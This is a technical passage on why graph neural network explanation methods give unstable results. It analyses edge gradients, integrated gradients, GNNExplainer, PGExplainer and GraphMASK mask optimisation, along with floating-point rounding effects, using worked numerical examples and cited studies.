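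They also tested whether each edge's gradient changed sign as they lowered its weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, using three types of GNN with one to five layers. The sign changed for only a small percentage of edges in node classification tasks, but for almost all edges in graph classification tasks. A gradient taken at weight 1 describes the effect of the first small reduction in the edge's weight, so for those graph classifiers it would often be a bad guide to the effect of removing the edge entirely.

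### What integrating along a path does and doesn't cure

Integrated gradients average over a path, which can even out jumps, as in the earlier threshold example, $\max(0,\, 2\omega_a + \omega_b - t)$. The plain gradient for edge $a$ jumped from 0 to 2 as $t$ moved from 3.001 to 2.999. The integrated gradient rises from 0 to 0.0007, because at $t = 2.999$ the unit is active for only the last 0.03% of the straight path from no edges to full edges.

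Integrated gradients are as unstable as plain gradients in the two-neighbour example. Scaling both edges by $t$ gives the ReLU an input of $t(x_a - x_b)$, which has the same sign all along the path. The unit is active throughout when $x_a = 1.00$ and never active when $x_a = 0.98$, so the integrated gradients jump from 10 and $-9.9$ to 0 and 0, exactly as the plain gradients do. This happens because the ReLU's corner runs through the baseline, so a small disturbance moves the entire path from one side of the corner to the other. In the threshold example, the path crosses the corner, and a small disturbance moves the crossing point only slightly.

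Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give a clearer example of this instability. They take the function $\max(y_2 - y_1,\, y_1 - y_2)$ with a baseline of zero and compare the points $(1,\, 1+\epsilon/2)$ and $(1,\, 1-\epsilon/2)$. The output is $\epsilon/2$ at both, yet the score of $y_1$ flips from $-1$ to 1 however small $\epsilon$ is. They also prove that if each partial derivative is at most $M$ in size and the gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$, the integrated gradient for input $i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $M + \frac{r_i}{2}L$, where $r_i$ is the range of that input. The factor of one half arises because points near the baseline hardly move when the input does. Integration therefore roughly halves the effect of curvature, but the bound still requires a smooth gradient.

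The failure extends beyond specially chosen functions. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove that if multiplying the input by any positive $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^k$, then integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal gradient times input divided by $k$. ReLU networks without biases satisfy this with $k = 1$. In a GNN that sums its neighbours' messages, uses ReLU and has no biases or self-connections, every path to the output crosses one edge per layer, so scaling all the edge weights by $\alpha$ scales the output by $\alpha^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The integrated gradient of each edge is therefore its plain edge gradient divided by $L$, so it ranks the edges identically and jumps wherever the gradient does. Biases, unmasked self-connections and the normalisation by node degree that many GNNs use break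 the exact equality, although *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which integrated gradients on deep ReLU networks generally behave much like gradient times input.

Integration also can't recover an edge whose gradient is zero along the whole path. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) makes this point about flat ReLU regions, and edge $b$ is an example at $x_a = 0.98$. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the scores to add up to the change in output, and here both scores and the change are zero.

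Other paths divide the same total differently, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Instead of raising both edge weights together, one can switch the edges on one at a time:

| Score | Edge $a$, $x_a = 1.00$ | Edge $a$, $x_a = 0.98$ | Edge $b$, $x_a = 1.00$ | Edge $b$, $x_a = 0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 10 | 0 | −9.9 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, straight path | 10 | 0 | −9.9 | 0 |
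| Deleting the edge | 0.1 | 0 | −9.9 | −9.8 |
| Switching on $a$, then $b$ | 10 | 9.8 | −9.9 | −9.8 |
| Switching on $b$, then $a$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders | 5.05 | 4.9 | −4.95 | −4.9 |

The scores in the last four rows are all stable for the same reason that deletion was stable earlier. Each is a difference between outputs, or an average of such differences. But the scores vary widely, from 0 to $-9.9$ for edge $b$, so stability alone isn't enough to choose between them.

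Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing credit without favouring any one order. The number of orders grows quickly, from two for two edges to more than 3.6 million for ten, so in practice a program averages over a random sample of them. The scores then depend on the random seed, even though the corner no longer affects them much.

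## Mathematical analysis of learned edge masks

An edge gradient has one correct value for a given model, graph and output, even where a small disturbance makes it jump. A learned mask, by contrast, solves a minimisation problem that can have many solutions. When there are several, the mask an explainer returns depends on the starting values and the penalties as well as on the model.

### Two interchangeable edges

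Suppose edges $a$ and $b$ bring identical messages to a node, and the logit for "positive" is

$$z = 4.6\,(m_a + m_b),$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the mask values. In the original graph both are 1, so the logit is 9.2 and the probability is 0.9999. The explainer minimises the logistic loss plus a size penalty of 0.05 per unit of mask:

$$L = \ln\big(1 + e^{-4.6(m_a+m_b)}\big) + 0.05\,(m_a+m_b)$$

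Only the total $s = m_a + m_b$ appears in $L$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{4.6}{1+e^{4.6s}} = 0.05, \qquad e^{4.6s} = \frac{4.6}{0.05} - 1 = 91, \qquad s = \frac{\ln 91}{4.6} \approx 0.98.$$

The left-hand side of the first equation is the drop in the logistic loss per unit of extra mask. It shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident, and at a mask total of 0.98 it no longer exceeds the penalty per unit of mask. At that total, $L$ is 0.060, compared with 0.100 for the full mask and 0.693 for an empty mask.

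Every split of the 0.98 between the two edges gives the same minimum loss. The masks (0.98, 0), (0, 0.98) and (0.49, 0.49) are all tied, for example, so the objective does not determine which edge should get the higher score. The tie occurs even though this loss is convex. A convex function has no inferior local minima, but its minimizers can still form a line. The size penalty creates the tie. Without it, increasing either mask value always lowers the loss, so the only minimizer is (1, 1).

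GNNExplainer would search for the minimum by gradient descent on $M$, where the mask values are $m = \sigma(M)$. If the masks start at (0.6, 0.4), small steps take them to about (0.59, 0.39), where their sum is optimal and descent stops. If they start at (0.4, 0.6), they end at about (0.39, 0.59). A cut-off of 0.5 then selects edge $a$ in the first run and edge $b$ in the second, so the two explanations have a Jaccard similarity of 0. Neither explanation is better, because deleting either edge lowers the logit by 4.6.

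### The entropy penalty and the starting values

In the runs above, the scores of 0.59 and 0.39 at least suggest that both edges matter. The entropy penalty removes this hint by favoring unequal scores. With a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, it adds 0.069 to the loss at (0.49, 0.49) but only 0.005 at (0.98, 0), so the even split becomes the point with the highest loss on the line.

The derivative of the entropy term explains the effect on descent. For one edge it is

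$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\,\beta H = -\frac{\beta}{|E|}\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = -\frac{\beta}{|E|}\,M.$$

Descent moves against the derivative, so this term pushes mask values above one half up and values below one half down, more strongly the further they are from one half. From (0.6, 0.4) the masks now go to (1, 0), and from (0.4, 0.6) to (0, 1), both with a loss of 0.060. The explainer rates one edge as fully important and its twin as irrelevant, and the random starting values alone determine which. If both masks start high, say at 0.9 and 0.8, descent ends at (1, 1), a worse local minimum with a loss of 0.100.

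Ying and colleagues observed that a penalty of this kind leads to good local minima in practice. Explanations can still vary from run to run, because several minima may have equally low objective values.

The edges don't have to be exactly interchangeable either. If edge $b$ contributes 4.5 per unit of mask instead of 4.6, the mask (1, 0) is better than (0, 1) by only 0.001, and descent from (0.4, 0.6) still ends at (0, 1).

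Real molecules show the same behaviour. Xu and colleagues examined 25 molecules from the MUTAG dataset that, like 1,4-dinitrobenzene, have two interchangeable nitro groups. GNNExplainer's total scores for the two groups differed by a factor of 1.67 on average and 2.93 at most. In the most extreme molecule, the two groups scored 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit.

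Exact symmetry, however, explains very little of GNNExplainer's variation between seeds. Xu and colleagues compared pairs of runs that had selected different edges, and one selection was the mirror image of the other in only 0.4% of these pairs. The remaining differences must have other causes, such as near-ties like 4.6 against 4.5, local minima of unequal quality, or descent that stopped early.

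### Multiplying the logit by ten

Now multiply the last layer's weights by ten, so that $z = 46\,(m_a + m_b)$. The predicted label is the same for every input. For a general weight $w$ and size penalty $\alpha$, the calculation above gives

$$s^* = \frac{1}{w}\ln\Big(\frac{w}{\alpha} - 1\Big),$$

as long as the result lies between 0 and 2. For $w = 46$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ it is $\ln(919)/46 \approx 0.15$. Even if one edge gets the whole total, its mask value is far below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 returns no edges at all.

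The total mask falls because each unit now adds ten times as much to the logit, while the logit at the best mask, $\ln(w/\alpha - 1)$, rises only from 4.5 to 6.8. The new total is therefore about a seventh of the old one.

| Logit per unit of mask | Probability, both edges present | Best total mask | Edges above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2 | both |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.83 | both |
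| 4.6 | 0.9999 | 0.98 | one, or none if the split is nearly even |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.53 | at most one |
| 46 | above 0.9999 | 0.15 | none |

The predicted label is "positive" in every row, and the two edges are the only evidence for it. The barely confident model in the first row yields an empty explanation because the edges improve the prediction too little to outweigh the penalty for including them. The extremely confident model in the last row also yields one, because a small fraction of an edge is enough to support the prediction.

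The empty list is a bad explanation of the rescaled model because deleting both edges would lower the model's probability from almost 1 to 0.5. This is true even if the change in confidence means that the model itself has changed. A mask value of 0.15 mainly reflects the scale of the logits, and a real edge is either present or absent. Rescaling also multiplies the edge gradients by ten but doesn't change their ranking. For masks, dividing the logits by ten inside the explainer's loss restores the original problem exactly. Using a top-$k$ rule avoids the empty list but still requires a choice between the twins.

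A strong entropy penalty can also hide the problem. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best mask for the rescaled model keeps one edge at about 0.125, so still no edge passes the cut-off. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.22, the best mask again has one edge at 1 and the other at 0. Changing $\beta$, which is not part of the model, can therefore switch the explanation of the same prediction between no edges and one edge.

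The other rescaling from the analysis of gradients, which multiplies one ReLU layer by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, has no effect on these masks. It leaves the output unchanged for every choice of edge weights, and GNNExplainer's objective contains only that output and the mask. (Shrinking a message can also disturb the model in ways that this linear example leaves out, which the controlled experiments on message size examine.)

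### When a mask follows the sign of the gradient

Masks are more determinate under certain conditions, where He et al. prove that GNNExplainer's output depends only on the sign of each edge gradient.

In the simplest case, a single linear layer, edge gradients and deletion give the same scores. The loss $-\ln\sigma(z)$ always falls when the logit $z$ rises, so the best mask without penalties keeps exactly the edges with positive scores. The mask doesn't preserve the sizes of those scores, so an edge that contributes 0.1 and an edge that contributes 10 both get a mask value of 1.

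For deeper and nonlinear networks, Proposition 4.2 of the paper covers one edge at a time, with the other edges held fixed. If the derivative $\partial z/\partial\omega_{ij}$ is positive for every value of $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the logit increases over the whole interval and the best value is 1. If the derivative is negative throughout, the best value is 0. GNNExplainer, however, changes all the masks together, and He and colleagues acknowledge that treating edges separately may miss dependencies between them.

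The size penalty changes the condition. Let $p$ be the probability of the original class on the masked graph. The derivative of the loss with the size penalty is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \omega_{ij}} = -(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\omega_{ij}} + \alpha,$$

so a mask value rises only while $(1-p)\,\partial z/\partial\omega_{ij}$ exceeds $\alpha$. In the two-edge example the edge gradient is 4.6 everywhere, which satisfies Proposition 4.2. But $(1-p) \times 4.6$ falls from 2.3 for an empty mask to 0.046 for a total of 1, and so drops below the price of 0.05 on the way. The sign rule by itself predicts (1, 1), and the penalised objective has its line of tied solutions instead. This is most likely to happen with confident models, because $1-p$ is then small long before all the useful edges are in the mask.

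He and colleagues analyse the penalties in an appendix. If the penalised derivative has the same sign for all mask values, the entropy term only speeds up the movement towards 0 or 1. They argue that the entropy term has no effect on average at the start, because the starting values average one half. However, individual starting values lie above or below one half, and in the two-edge example that difference determines the outcome.

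A test of the sign rule compared GNNExplainer with a baseline called Positive Gradients, which assigns 1 to an edge if its gradient exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. In one task, a one-layer linear GNN predicts whether a node in a 2,000-node graph has more red or more blue neighbours. Ten of the nodes are red, ten are blue and the rest are grey. The two methods' masks had an average cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means the masks are proportional. In another task, a four-layer network predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node, and the average similarity was 0.85.

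The 0.998 is much stronger evidence than the 0.85. Cosine similarity is already high between masks without negative entries. For example, a large mask of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a similarity of about 0.87 to a mask of ones. He and colleagues also used different explainer settings for the two networks. For the linear network, they switched off the entropy penalty and used a learning rate of 0.5 so that the masks would converge. For the four-layer network, they report 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. PyTorch Geometric's implementation uses the Adam optimiser, whose steps are usually no larger than the learning rate. One hundred steps can move $M$ by about 0.3, enough to take a mask value from 0.5 to 0.57. Much of the final mask may therefore have come from the random start.

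Proposition 4.2 assumes that the gradient never changes sign between zero and full edge weight. When He and colleagues counted sign changes on eight datasets, this held for most edges in node classification, with slightly more exceptions in deeper networks, but for almost none in graph classification. The task may not be the only reason for the difference, because the graph classifiers also used layer normalisation, which can make the output depend on an edge's weight in complicated ways. Among the graph classifiers, the attention networks with four and five layers performed at chance on the Graph-SST2 dataset.

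### Edges whose gradient is near zero or changes sign

If an edge has a gradient near zero, the prediction loss barely changes its mask value, so the penalties and the starting value determine the result. Without penalties, the mask value stays close to where it started. In the red and blue task, the edges to grey nodes had near-zero gradients, and the size penalty pushed their mask values towards 0. GNNExplainer also assigns 0 to edges that count against the prediction, so a user cannot tell from a 0 alone which kind of edge it is. He and colleagues could distinguish the two kinds by running the explainer again with the opposite class as its target. The difference between the masks from the two runs had a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients.

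The entropy penalty can have a worse effect. For an irrelevant edge only the two penalties are left, and descent raises the mask value if

$$M > \frac{\alpha\,|E|}{\beta}.$$

He and colleagues report PyTorch Geometric's defaults as $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$. With these values and a graph of 20 edges, the right-hand side is 0.1, so an irrelevant edge whose mask starts above 0.525 will move towards 1, given enough steps. With 200 edges, the mask would have to start above 0.73. On small graphs, a high mask value can therefore come from the random seed and the penalties alone. Running the explainer with several seeds would expose most such edges, since they would score high in some runs and low in others.

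The starting value can also matter when the gradient changes sign. Suppose that, with all other edges fixed, the logit is $4(\omega - 0.4)^2$, where $\omega$ is one edge's weight. Its slope is negative below 0.4 and positive above. Starting from 0.5, descent on the loss raises the weight to 1, where the logit is 1.44. Starting from 0.3, it lowers the weight to 0, where the logit is only 0.64. Unlike in the two-edge example, the end points aren't equally good, and comparing the two losses would show that the second run ended at the worse one.

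In most of the networks that He and colleagues tested, the gradient changed more often from positive at full weight to negative at a lower weight than the other way round. They suggest that this may explain why GNNExplainer still resembled Positive Gradients in graph classification. The penalties favour masks near 0 or 1, and an edge with a positive gradient at full weight may well end up at 1. When the gradient is negative at full weight and positive at a lower weight, the logit peaks somewhere in between. For example, if the logit is $1 - 4(\omega - 0.6)^2$, it is highest at a weight of 0.6, although the real graph can only include the edge or leave it out.

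### A separate weight in each layer

Part of the difficulty comes from giving an edge the same weight in every layer. Consider a two-layer GNN that is linear in the node features, in which information goes from node $v$ to its neighbour and back to $v$. If one weight $\omega$ applies in both directions, this route contributes $c\,\omega^2$ to the logit for some constant $c$, so the logit is not linear in the edge weight. The gradient of this term at full weight ($\omega = 1$) is $2c$, but deleting the edge removes only $c$.

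A layerwise explanation gives the edge its own weight in each layer, so the route contributes $c\,\omega^{(1)}\omega^{(2)}$. The gradient with respect to either weight is now $c$, the same as the effect of deleting the edge in that layer. He and colleagues prove this for linear GNNs of any depth by writing the logit as a sum over all routes from the input features to the output. Each route crosses exactly one edge per layer, so the logit is linear in the weights of any single layer. The scores within a layer also add up to the full logit, and removing several edges from one layer changes the logit by exactly the sum of their scores.

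In a linear network, layerwise gradients therefore cannot saturate or jump at a corner. With ReLU, both problems return because deleting an edge may switch units on or off. In the four-layer network, He and colleagues found very high similarity between layerwise gradients and layerwise deletion, which supports the linear analysis as a description of average behaviour.

Using separate mask weights for each layer doesn't remove the ties in a mask objective. The two-edge example has only one layer, so its layerwise mask is the same as the ordinary one.

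### Training one explainer on many graphs

PGExplainer and GraphMASK use one trained scoring network for all graphs, so unlike GNNExplainer, they can't set each edge's score freely. In the two-edge example, the scoring network's inputs for $a$ and $b$ are identical, so both edges must get the same score, which rules out the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1). With an entropy weight of 0.1, the best equal mask is (1, 1), which keeps both edges and has a loss of 0.100. This loss is slightly worse than that of the one-edge masks, but the mask describes the model much better. Without the entropy penalty, the best equal mask would be (0.49, 0.49), and a cut-off of 0.5 would return neither edge.

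Xu and colleagues got results that agree with this when they calculated how much scores differ between edges that a symmetry of the graph swaps. For PGExplainer, the difference was zero on MUTAG and negligible on a protein dataset, while for GNNExplainer it was 0.16 on MUTAG and 0.18 on the protein dataset.

Training on many graphs also limits hindsight bias, as in the earlier example of a model that compares the numbers of black and blue edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues ran this test on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges, with a model that was always right. When black edges outnumber blue ones, the correct explanation contains every black and blue edge, but keeping one black edge is enough to preserve the answer. A graph with four black edges therefore has four equally small masks that preserve the answer, and two independent random choices among them would agree only a quarter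 of the time.

| Method | Share of selected edges that are correct | Share of correct edges selected |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search for the smallest mask | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMASK, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMASK, trained on many graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The two GraphMASK rows are the most informative comparison because both versions use the same kind of gates and the same objective. Sharing the scoring network across graphs raised the proportion of correct edges found from 26.2% to 100%. Exhaustive search did no better than GNNExplainer, so a better optimiser wouldn't have helped. The task suits a shared scorer unusually well, because an edge's colour alone determines whether it counts. If an edge matters only because some distant alternative is missing, the node representations may not contain that information.

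The same comparison on a question-answering model gave a similar result. With separate optimisation, 0.4% of the edges GraphMASK kept were in the bottom layer and 91.0% were in the top layer. Yet dropping all bottom-layer edges lowered the model's accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer. Removing a whole layer of edges is a crude intervention, but a difference this large is hard to reconcile with the separately optimised masks.

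Training the explainer still involves randomness. Retraining GraphMASK with different seeds gave substantial but imperfect agreement, and *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) found that PGExplainer's selections also differ between runs, though less than GNNExplainer's. A user who trains the explainer only once won't notice this variation, because its repeated explanations will match exactly, including any arbitrary selections that resulted from training.

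### A stability bound for GraphMASK

For a trained scoring network one can also bound how much a score changes when the graph does. Theorem 3 of Agarwal and colleagues does this for GraphMASK. They write the raw score of the edge between $u$ and $v$ in a given layer as

$$r_{uv} = W_2\,\text{softplus}\big(\text{LN}(W_1 q_{uv})\big),$$

where $q_{uv}$ joins the representations of the two nodes, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the scorer's weights, and LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a disturbance turns $q_{uv}$ into $q'_{uv}$, the theorem states that

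$$|r'_{uv} - r_{uv}| \le C_{\text{SP}}\,C_{\text{LN}}\,\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert q'_{uv} - q_{uv}\rVert.$$

$C_{\text{SP}}$ and $C_{\text{LN}}$ are the Lipschitz constants of softplus and of the normalisation. The proof bounds how much each step of the scorer can enlarge a change in its input. $W_1$ multiplies the change by at most $\lVert W_1\rVert$, the normalisation by at most $C_{\text{LN}}$, softplus by at most 1, and $W_2$ by at most $\lVert W_2\rVert$. The weights are constants because training has finished. No such argument works for GNNExplainer, because a tiny change in the graph or the initialisation can make gradient descent reach a different minimum.

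The main weakness of the same paper's bound for gradients is that it fails for ReLU. The theorem avoids this because the explanation is the scorer's output, so the scorer only has to be Lipschitz. The argument works equally well for the original GraphMASK, which uses ReLU in place of softplus.

Agarwal and colleagues' treatment of layer normalisation is less satisfactory. They regard the mean and standard deviation as constants fixed by training, which makes $C_{\text{LN}}$ one over the standard deviation. Standard layer normalisation, however, recalculates both from every vector and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, often $10^{-5}$. With that value, the vector (5.001, 4.999), which has mean 5 and variance $10^{-6}$, normalises to about (0.30, −0.30). Changing each entry by 0.002 gives (4.999, 5.001), which normalises to about (−0.30, 0.30),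 so normalisation enlarges the change about 300 times. A valid constant is $1/\sqrt{\epsilon} \approx 316$, multiplied by the largest of any learned scaling factors, but the resulting bound is so loose that it guarantees little by itself. Typical vectors have a much larger spread, and for them the amplification is far smaller.

The bound also applies directly only to the raw score. The probability that a gate is open is a sigmoid of that score, so it changes at most a quarter as fast, and the bound extends to it. The bound doesn't extend to the final choice to keep or drop an edge, because a small change in the score can flip that choice near the threshold. Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1 after training. An edge with a probability of 0.99 needs a change of about 4.6 in its raw score to fall below one half, so small disturbances should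 rarely flip it.

The remaining quantity is the change in the node representations, $\lVert q'_{uv} - q_{uv}\rVert$, which depends on the GNN. In the first layer, $q_{uv}$ contains only the features of the two nodes, so deleting another edge does not change the score. With a separately optimised mask, by contrast, deleting edge $b$ in the two-edge example can raise the mask of edge $a$ from 0 to 0.98, because $a$ then has to supply the whole logit. In later layers, the representations contain information from further away, so GraphMASK's scores can also change. Some of that change is legitimate, since the model's own messages have changed.

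The theorem's bound applies to each layer of GraphMASK separately, because GraphMASK calculates all its gates from the representations in the original, unmasked model. Agarwal and colleagues extend the theorem to several layers by multiplying the layers' constants. This would be right if each layer's scores were the input to the next layer's scorer, but it isn't needed for GraphMASK.

Training an explainer doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. In the measurements that accompany the theorem, GraphMASK was by far the most stable method on a graph of credit defaulters, with an instability of 0.036. PGExplainer also trains a shared network, but its instability was 0.364, only slightly below the 0.376 for random edges.

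### Trained scores that depend on their surroundings

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu et al., 2026) offers one explanation of why some trained scores are steadier than others. It studies self-interpretable GNNs, which train a mask-producing network together with the classifier. When the model's own mask weakens the unimportant edges and the model runs again on the masked graph, some scores change, even though the weights and random seed are the same. The masked edges carry weaker messages, which changes the node representations that the scores depend on.

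On a synthetic dataset with known explanations, the changes mostly affected some of the unimportant edges. Tai and colleagues hypothesise that training gives certain edges a firm positive or negative signal, which comes from the edge's own two nodes and persists when its neighbourhood changes. The remaining edges lack this signal, so their scores depend on their neighbourhood. A high score on one of these edges may therefore be a side effect of what surrounds it.

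With weak size penalties, the important edges kept stable scores. As the penalty grew, changes in their scores became more closely correlated with changes in the scores of neighbouring edges, and at the largest setting the correlation could exceed that of the unimportant edges. Accuracy also fell, from 95–97% to about 93% and then to 81%. At that point the penalty had damaged the classifier itself, so part of the instability comes from a worse model. The correlations come from one architecture on one dataset, and neighbouring edges share a node, which would make their scores move together even without the proposed signals. The observations fit the hypothesis but don't rule out this simpler explanation.

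## Numerical tests of rounding, saturation and summation order

The calculations so far have assumed exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds almost every result. The rounding errors are usually far too small to affect a prediction, but they can change an explanation, because explainers compare scores that may be nearly equal and sometimes check whether a number is exactly zero.

### A probability that rounds to 1

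Suppose three edges contribute 1, 0.6 and 0.4 to a binary logit. The logit is 2, the probability $p$ is 0.881, and the derivative of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p) \approx 0.105$. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged but raises the logit to 20 and the exact probability to $1 - 2.1\times10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic the closest number below 1 is about $6\times10^{-8}$ away, so the program stores the probability as exactly 1. If it computes the derivative from the stored value, it gets $1 \times (1-1) = 0$.

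| Score | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gradient at logit 2 | 0.105 | 0.063 | 0.042 |
| Probability gradient at logit 20, exact | $2.1\times10^{-8}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ | $0.8\times10^{-8}$ |
| Probability gradient at logit 20, 32-bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit gradient at logit 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The model is saturated at a logit of 20, but the exact gradients still rank the edges correctly, and a 32-bit float can represent $2.1\times10^{-8}$. The ranking is lost when the program computes $1-p$ by subtraction. Computing it as $\sigma(-z)$ instead gives $2.1\times10^{-9}$ and preserves the ranking.

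All three gradients share the factor $p(1-p)$, so the edges keep their ranking until the logit reaches about 17, where this factor rounds to zero and every gradient becomes zero. This happens at about 37 in 64-bit arithmetic, and at about 8 and 6 in the two common 16-bit formats, half precision and bfloat16 respectively.

When all the scores are 0, the top-$k$ explanation depends only on how the code handles ties. DIG, a library of graph learning methods, has two selection routines that handle them differently. One keeps every edge that scores at least the threshold, so it returns the whole graph. The other keeps only edges that score above the threshold, so it returns no edges.

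A softmax with two outputs can produce a wrong ranking instead of a tie. If the logits are 20 and 0, the exact derivatives of the winning probability with respect to them are $2.1\times10^{-9}$ and $-2.1\times10^{-9}$. The usual formulas, $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $-p_1p_2$, give 0 for the first and the correct value for the second. Edges that affect the prediction only by raising the winning logit therefore score zero, while those that affect it only by lowering the other logit keep their scores.

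Differentiating the logit avoids these problems, and Sarpong and Commey already define attribution for multi-class models on the logit. This measures something slightly different from the probability gradient, though, because an edge that raises every class's logit equally has a positive logit gradient but no effect on the probabilities. The difference between the predicted class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes is usually a better target.

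Integrated gradients of the probability are less vulnerable, because the path from the empty graph passes through small logits where the sigmoid is steep. In the example, 50 equal steps give scores that add up to 0.5, the correct change in probability. Too few steps can still miss the steep part. With a logit of 200 and ten steps, the first midpoint is at a logit of 10 and the scores add up to only 0.0009, an error that a completeness check exposes.

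### Exact zeros in GNNExplainer

PyTorch Geometric's version of GNNExplainer marks every edge whose gradient is exactly 0 in the first step as uninvolved in the prediction. At the end, it sets the scores of those edges to 0, regardless of how the optimiser changed them. This is a sensible way to exclude edges outside the computation graph, but it can also exclude edges inside the graph whose gradients are 0 because of saturation.

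Suppose the full logit is 40. The masks start near one half, so the masked logit is about 20. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is $p-1$, which a program computes as 0 if it uses the stored probability, because that probability has been rounded to 1. Every edge then gets a final score of 0, although the prediction depends entirely on the edges. Large logits also shrink the optimal mask because of the objective itself, but these zero scores are caused by rounding.

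### Low temperatures in PGExplainer

The random edge weights that PGExplainer uses in training saturate in the same way. For an edge with parameter $q = 2$, a temperature of 0.1 and a random draw of 0.5, the sigmoid receives

$$\frac{\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.5 + 2}{0.1} = 20.$$

The stored weight is 1 and its computed derivative with respect to $q$ is 0, so the edge's parameter gets no training signal from this draw. The same is true for more than half of all possible draws.

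The other draws make up for this. For draws between about 0.08 and 0.18, the weight lies between 0.01 and 0.99 and its slope can reach 2.5. The average slope over all draws is about 0.11, and rounding removes almost none of it. A low temperature therefore mainly makes the training signal noisier, because the signal comes from large slopes on a few draws, and this gives the random seed more influence.

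A temperature of 0.1 is also lower than common settings. The example code in DGL, another GNN library, lowers the temperature from 5 towards 1, and DIG's defaults cover the same range. At a temperature of 1, the input to the sigmoid in the example would be only 2.

After training, both libraries drop the noise and the temperature and report $\sigma(q)$. These scores can still tie. In 32-bit arithmetic, edges with $q = 18$ and $q = 25$ both score exactly 1, but ranking by $q$ would distinguish them.

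### Guarding the logarithm

The entropy penalty contains the term $(1-m)\ln(1-m)$, which approaches 0 as the mask value $m$ approaches 1. At exactly $m = 1$, a program multiplies 0 by minus infinity and gets "not a number" (NaN), as does any later calculation that uses the result. PyTorch Geometric prevents this by adding $10^{-15}$ inside each logarithm, and DGL uses the same constant in its GNNExplainer. The logarithm is then $-34.5$ instead of minus infinity, and the product is correctly 0.

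The constant $10^{-15}$ prevents the invalid value but doesn't help a saturated mask recover. If $M = 20$, the program stores $m = 1$ and computes the sigmoid's slope as 0, so no part of the loss can change $M$ any more. Saturation is unlikely with PyTorch Geometric's defaults of 100 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, because $M$ can move by only about 1, which takes a mask value from 0.5 to 0.73. At a learning rate of 0.5, 40 steps could be enough to reach 20. In half precision, the smallest positive number is about $6\times10^{-8}$, so the constant rounds to 0 and no longer prevents the invalid value.

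The two PGExplainer implementations keep mask values further from 0 and 1. Before taking the logarithms, DGL squeezes the values into the range 0.01 to 0.99, and DIG into 0.005 to 0.995. Both also add $10^{-6}$ to the probability of the predicted class before taking its logarithm, which weakens the gradient most for the masks that lower this probability most. If a sampled mask reduces the probability to $10^{-8}$, the derivative of $-\ln p$ with respect to the logit is almost exactly $-1$, but the derivative of $-\ln(p + 10^{-6})$ is about $-0.01$.

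PyTorch Geometric computes this loss directly from the logits if the user declares that the model returns logits. If the user declares that a multi-class model returns probabilities, the library takes their logarithm with no guard.

### Dividing by a tiny maximum

Scores are commonly divided by the largest absolute score, so that the top edge gets a 1. This is a problem when the largest score is a rounding error. Suppose three edges each have an exact gradient of 0 because contributions of 1,000 and −1,000 cancel along different routes. Near 1,000, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so the computed gradients might be 0.00006, 0 and −0.00006. Division turns these into 1, 0 and −1, which looks like strong evidence for one edge and against another. A second run that adds the contributions in a different order could swap the 1 and the −1.

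Higher precision doesn't improve the normalised scores. In 64-bit arithmetic the errors shrink to about $10^{-13}$, but normalisation still scales the largest one to 1. If all the computed gradients are exactly 0, the division returns "not a number".

### Why the order of addition matters

PyTorch Geometric is built on PyTorch. According to the PyTorch documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2026), single precision (32-bit) carries about 7 decimal digits and double precision (64-bit) about 16. A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, which is why adding 1 to $10^8$ had no effect in the earlier example.

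Summation order can matter even when the numbers are small. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) - 0.3$ is exactly 0, but $(0.1 - 0.3) + 0.2$ is about $-1.5\times10^{-8}$. This difference would hardly ever affect a prediction, but it can affect PyTorch Geometric's test for exact zeros. Suppose the three numbers are gradients that the backward pass adds up at a node, and the explainer is scoring an edge into that node. In the first order, the edge's gradient and final score are both 0. In the second, the gradient is nonzero, so the edge counts as involved, and with the default settings its final mask value will probably be somewhere near one half. Gradients in a trained network should rarely cancel this exactly unless the graph or the weights have special structure.

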